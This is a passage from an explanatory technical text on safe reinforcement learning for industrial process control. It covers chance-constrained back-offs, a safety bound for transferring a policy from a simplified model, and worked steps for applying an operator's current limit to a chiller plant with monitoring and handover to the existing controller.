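On a larger plant, many uncertain quantities affect each limit, and there is no simple formula for the back-off. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, find it by simulation. They write each limit as h(xₜ) ≤ 0 and train the policy to satisfy a tighter one, where b is the back-off:

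h(xₜ) + b ≤ 0

They first train a policy without back-offs and simulate it many times with different disturbances and plant parameters. For each limit and time step, the initial back-off is a high percentile of the simulated values minus their average. For example, if the temperature at some step averages 78 °C and its 99th percentile is 80.5 °C, the initial back-off is 2.5 °C.

Each of these values applies to a single limit at a single step, but the aim is for a whole run to stay within all the limits with a required probability. The software therefore searches for a scaling of the back-offs that just achieves this. For each trial scaling, it retrains the policy, simulates it again and calculates a lower confidence bound on the share of runs that satisfy every limit at every step. The search aims for the scaling at which that bound just meets the required probability. Each retraining starts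 from the previous policy, and the examples needed no more than 13 rounds.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria produce a blue pigment. The constraints limited the nitrate concentration and the ratio of pigment to biomass. In one case they knew the equations but not the exact parameters, and in the other they used a statistical model fitted to only eight runs. The constraint satisfaction figures come from 1,000 simulated runs per policy.

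| Model | Required share of runs within all limits | Without back-offs | With back-offs | Product lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations, uncertain parameters | 99% | 51% | 100% | 2.4% |
| Model learned from eight runs | 95% | 24% | 97% | 10.5% |

The back-offs reduced production much more with the learned model, even though the required probability of staying within the limits was lower. The two cases also differed in their disturbances and penalties, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing less about the plant. The policies without back-offs made part of their extra product by breaking the limits.

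The guarantee covers only the uncertainty included in the simulation, so a fault that the simulation leaves out, such as a biased sensor, can still cause constraint violations. The final policy also needs to be tested on fresh runs.

The method's limits are fixed and every new back-off requires retraining, which is a drawback for runtime constraints. A constraint-conditioned policy can avoid this because the engineer can pass it a limit of 1.364 instead of 1.5 without changing its weights, then simulate it to see whether that margin is large enough. Repeating this for a range of limits and loads produces a table of back-offs that the software can use as soon as an operator makes a request.

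The policy then has to handle tighter thresholds than any operator will enter. If operators may set limits down to 1.2, the chiller policy needs training on limits as low as 1.09, and lower still to allow for uncertainty in the factor.

### Transferring a policy from a simplified model

Back-offs deal with errors that the engineer can simulate, but a simplified training model omits some of the plant's behaviour, often the small control loops that carry out the policy's commands. For instance, a policy may set the target temperature for a chiller's outlet water while the chiller's own controller moves the valves. If training assumes that the water reaches the new temperature immediately, the policy can give commands that the real chiller follows too slowly to stay within a limit.

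Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, calculate how much safety this simplification can cost. The policy trains on a model in which every command takes effect at once, and the real system adds a local controller that tracks the commands. They prove this lower bound:

probability of staying safe ≥ 1 − δ − K·(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

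Here δ is the violation probability that training allows in the simplified model, and e₀ is the local controller's tracking error at the start. D is the total of all changes in the command during the run, and β is the tracking error that each unit of change adds. α is the share of the previous error that remains at each step, and K measures how strongly a tracking error can affect the rest of the system.

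Suppose K is 0.1, α and β are both 0.5, D is 0.4 and the initial error is zero. The last term is then 0.04. If training allows a 1% chance of a violation, the real system stays safe with a probability of at least 95%. Rabiei and colleagues suggest compensating with a stricter safety requirement in training, but in this example even a perfect policy would have a guarantee of only 96%. Raising the guarantee above that would require a better local controller or smaller changes in the commands.

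The proof assumes that the simplified model is otherwise exact, so it doesn't cover a fouled heat exchanger. It also assumes that the variables the policy controls don't affect the inner loop. In a chiller, warmer return water could break that assumption by making the local controller's job harder.

One test of the idea used a simulated drone that had to fly to a target without crossing a line. The test varied how fast the drone's tilt controller responded and how well it damped oscillations, with 100 starting conditions for each combination. The drone crossed the line only with controllers that were both slow and poorly damped. Each of the other controllers had no violations in its 100 runs, which shows with 95% confidence that its violation rate was below about 3%.

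The theorem requires the expected number of violating steps in an episode to be at most δ, but the training code limited the average share of violating steps to 2.5%. In a 100-step episode, that would allow about 2.5 violating steps on average, so the theorem doesn't certify the drone's policy. The experiment still supports the more general point that poor tracking reduces safety.

According to Rabiei and colleagues, earlier work on safe transfer, including SPiDR (2025), typically either assumes that disturbances stay within known bounds or limits only the expected total cost. They kept their own safe region fixed, so they didn't test a limit that changed after training.

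### From the operator's request to the plant

Suppose the policy is running the two chillers and an operator asks it to limit chiller 1's motor current to 1.5 until six in the morning. The policy trained with thresholds from 1.2 upwards. The load is 3 now and is forecast to peak at 3.3 overnight.

The software should first show the operator the variable, unit, threshold and end time, and ask for confirmation. The end time is included because operators often forget to lift limits. The software should then apply the back-off, because the later checks have to use the number the policy will receive. For this request, that number is 1.364, which is within the trained range. A request for 1.3 would become 1.18, which is below the range, so the software should refuse it or give control to the existing controller.

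At the forecast peak of 3.3, chiller 1 has to supply at least 1.3, because chiller 2 can supply only 2. The threshold of 1.364 is therefore feasible all night. If the peak were 3.4, chiller 1 would have to supply 1.4 and the request would be infeasible, but it would still pass a check that used the operator's 1.5.

The next step is to simulate the night from the plant's present state, with different values for the current factor and the load. If the factor could be as high as 1.15, the threshold has to fall to 1.304, which leaves almost no room at the peak. The operator can then either accept a small risk of exceeding the limit or shed some load. Where there is no accurate simulator, as was the case for Luo and colleagues, the check could use a model learned from the plant's records, but only for conditions the records cover.

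If the simulation succeeds, the software can lower the threshold gradually, for example from 2 to 1.364 in steps of at most 0.1 every five minutes. The change takes 35 minutes and lets the software check the back-off before chiller 1 reaches its final setting. After the first step, u1 is 1.9 and the current should be 2.09. If the ammeter reads 2.19, the real factor is about 1.15, and the software can correct the final threshold to 1.304.

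Gradual changes also help the local controllers keep up. With the values used to illustrate Rabiei and colleagues' bound, a single jump of 0.4 in a command causes a tracking error of 0.2, while ten steps of 0.04 never cause an error above 0.04. The bound is the same in both cases because it depends only on the total change. During the ramp, however, the motor still draws more than 1.5. If the bearing is already dangerously hot, the operator should cut chiller 1 at once and accept a temporary shortage of cooling if chiller 2 can't respond in time.

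While the limit applies, the software should monitor the distance to the limit and the difference between the predicted and measured current. The difference can reveal a problem earlier. A current of 1.45 is within the limit, but if u1 is only 1.25, the factor has risen to 1.16 and the current will exceed the limit as soon as the load requires more from chiller 1. A reading that stays constant while u1 changes suggests a stuck sensor. The software should also check that the building is receiving all its cooling.

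Before the trial, the engineers need to decide what will end the policy's control. Reasonable triggers include a current above 1.5 for two consecutive readings, a missing measurement, or a prediction error larger than the back-off allows. For a slow process such as a reactor, the policy's control has to end before the temperature reaches the limit, because its last actions will continue to affect the plant for some time. Luo and colleagues discarded two hours of data after every handover for a similar reason.

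The existing controller must receive the operator's limit too. If it has only its original settings, it may return chiller 1 to an output of 2, and the motor will draw 2.2. The handover would then cause a larger violation than the one that triggered it. Engineers should test the handover while a limit is active, first in simulation and then on the plant at a safe load.

As in the cooling trials, a person should find out why the policy failed and then decide when it may resume control. If dirt in the chiller caused the failure, cleaning the chiller will change the current factor again, so someone needs to measure that factor before giving the policy another limit.
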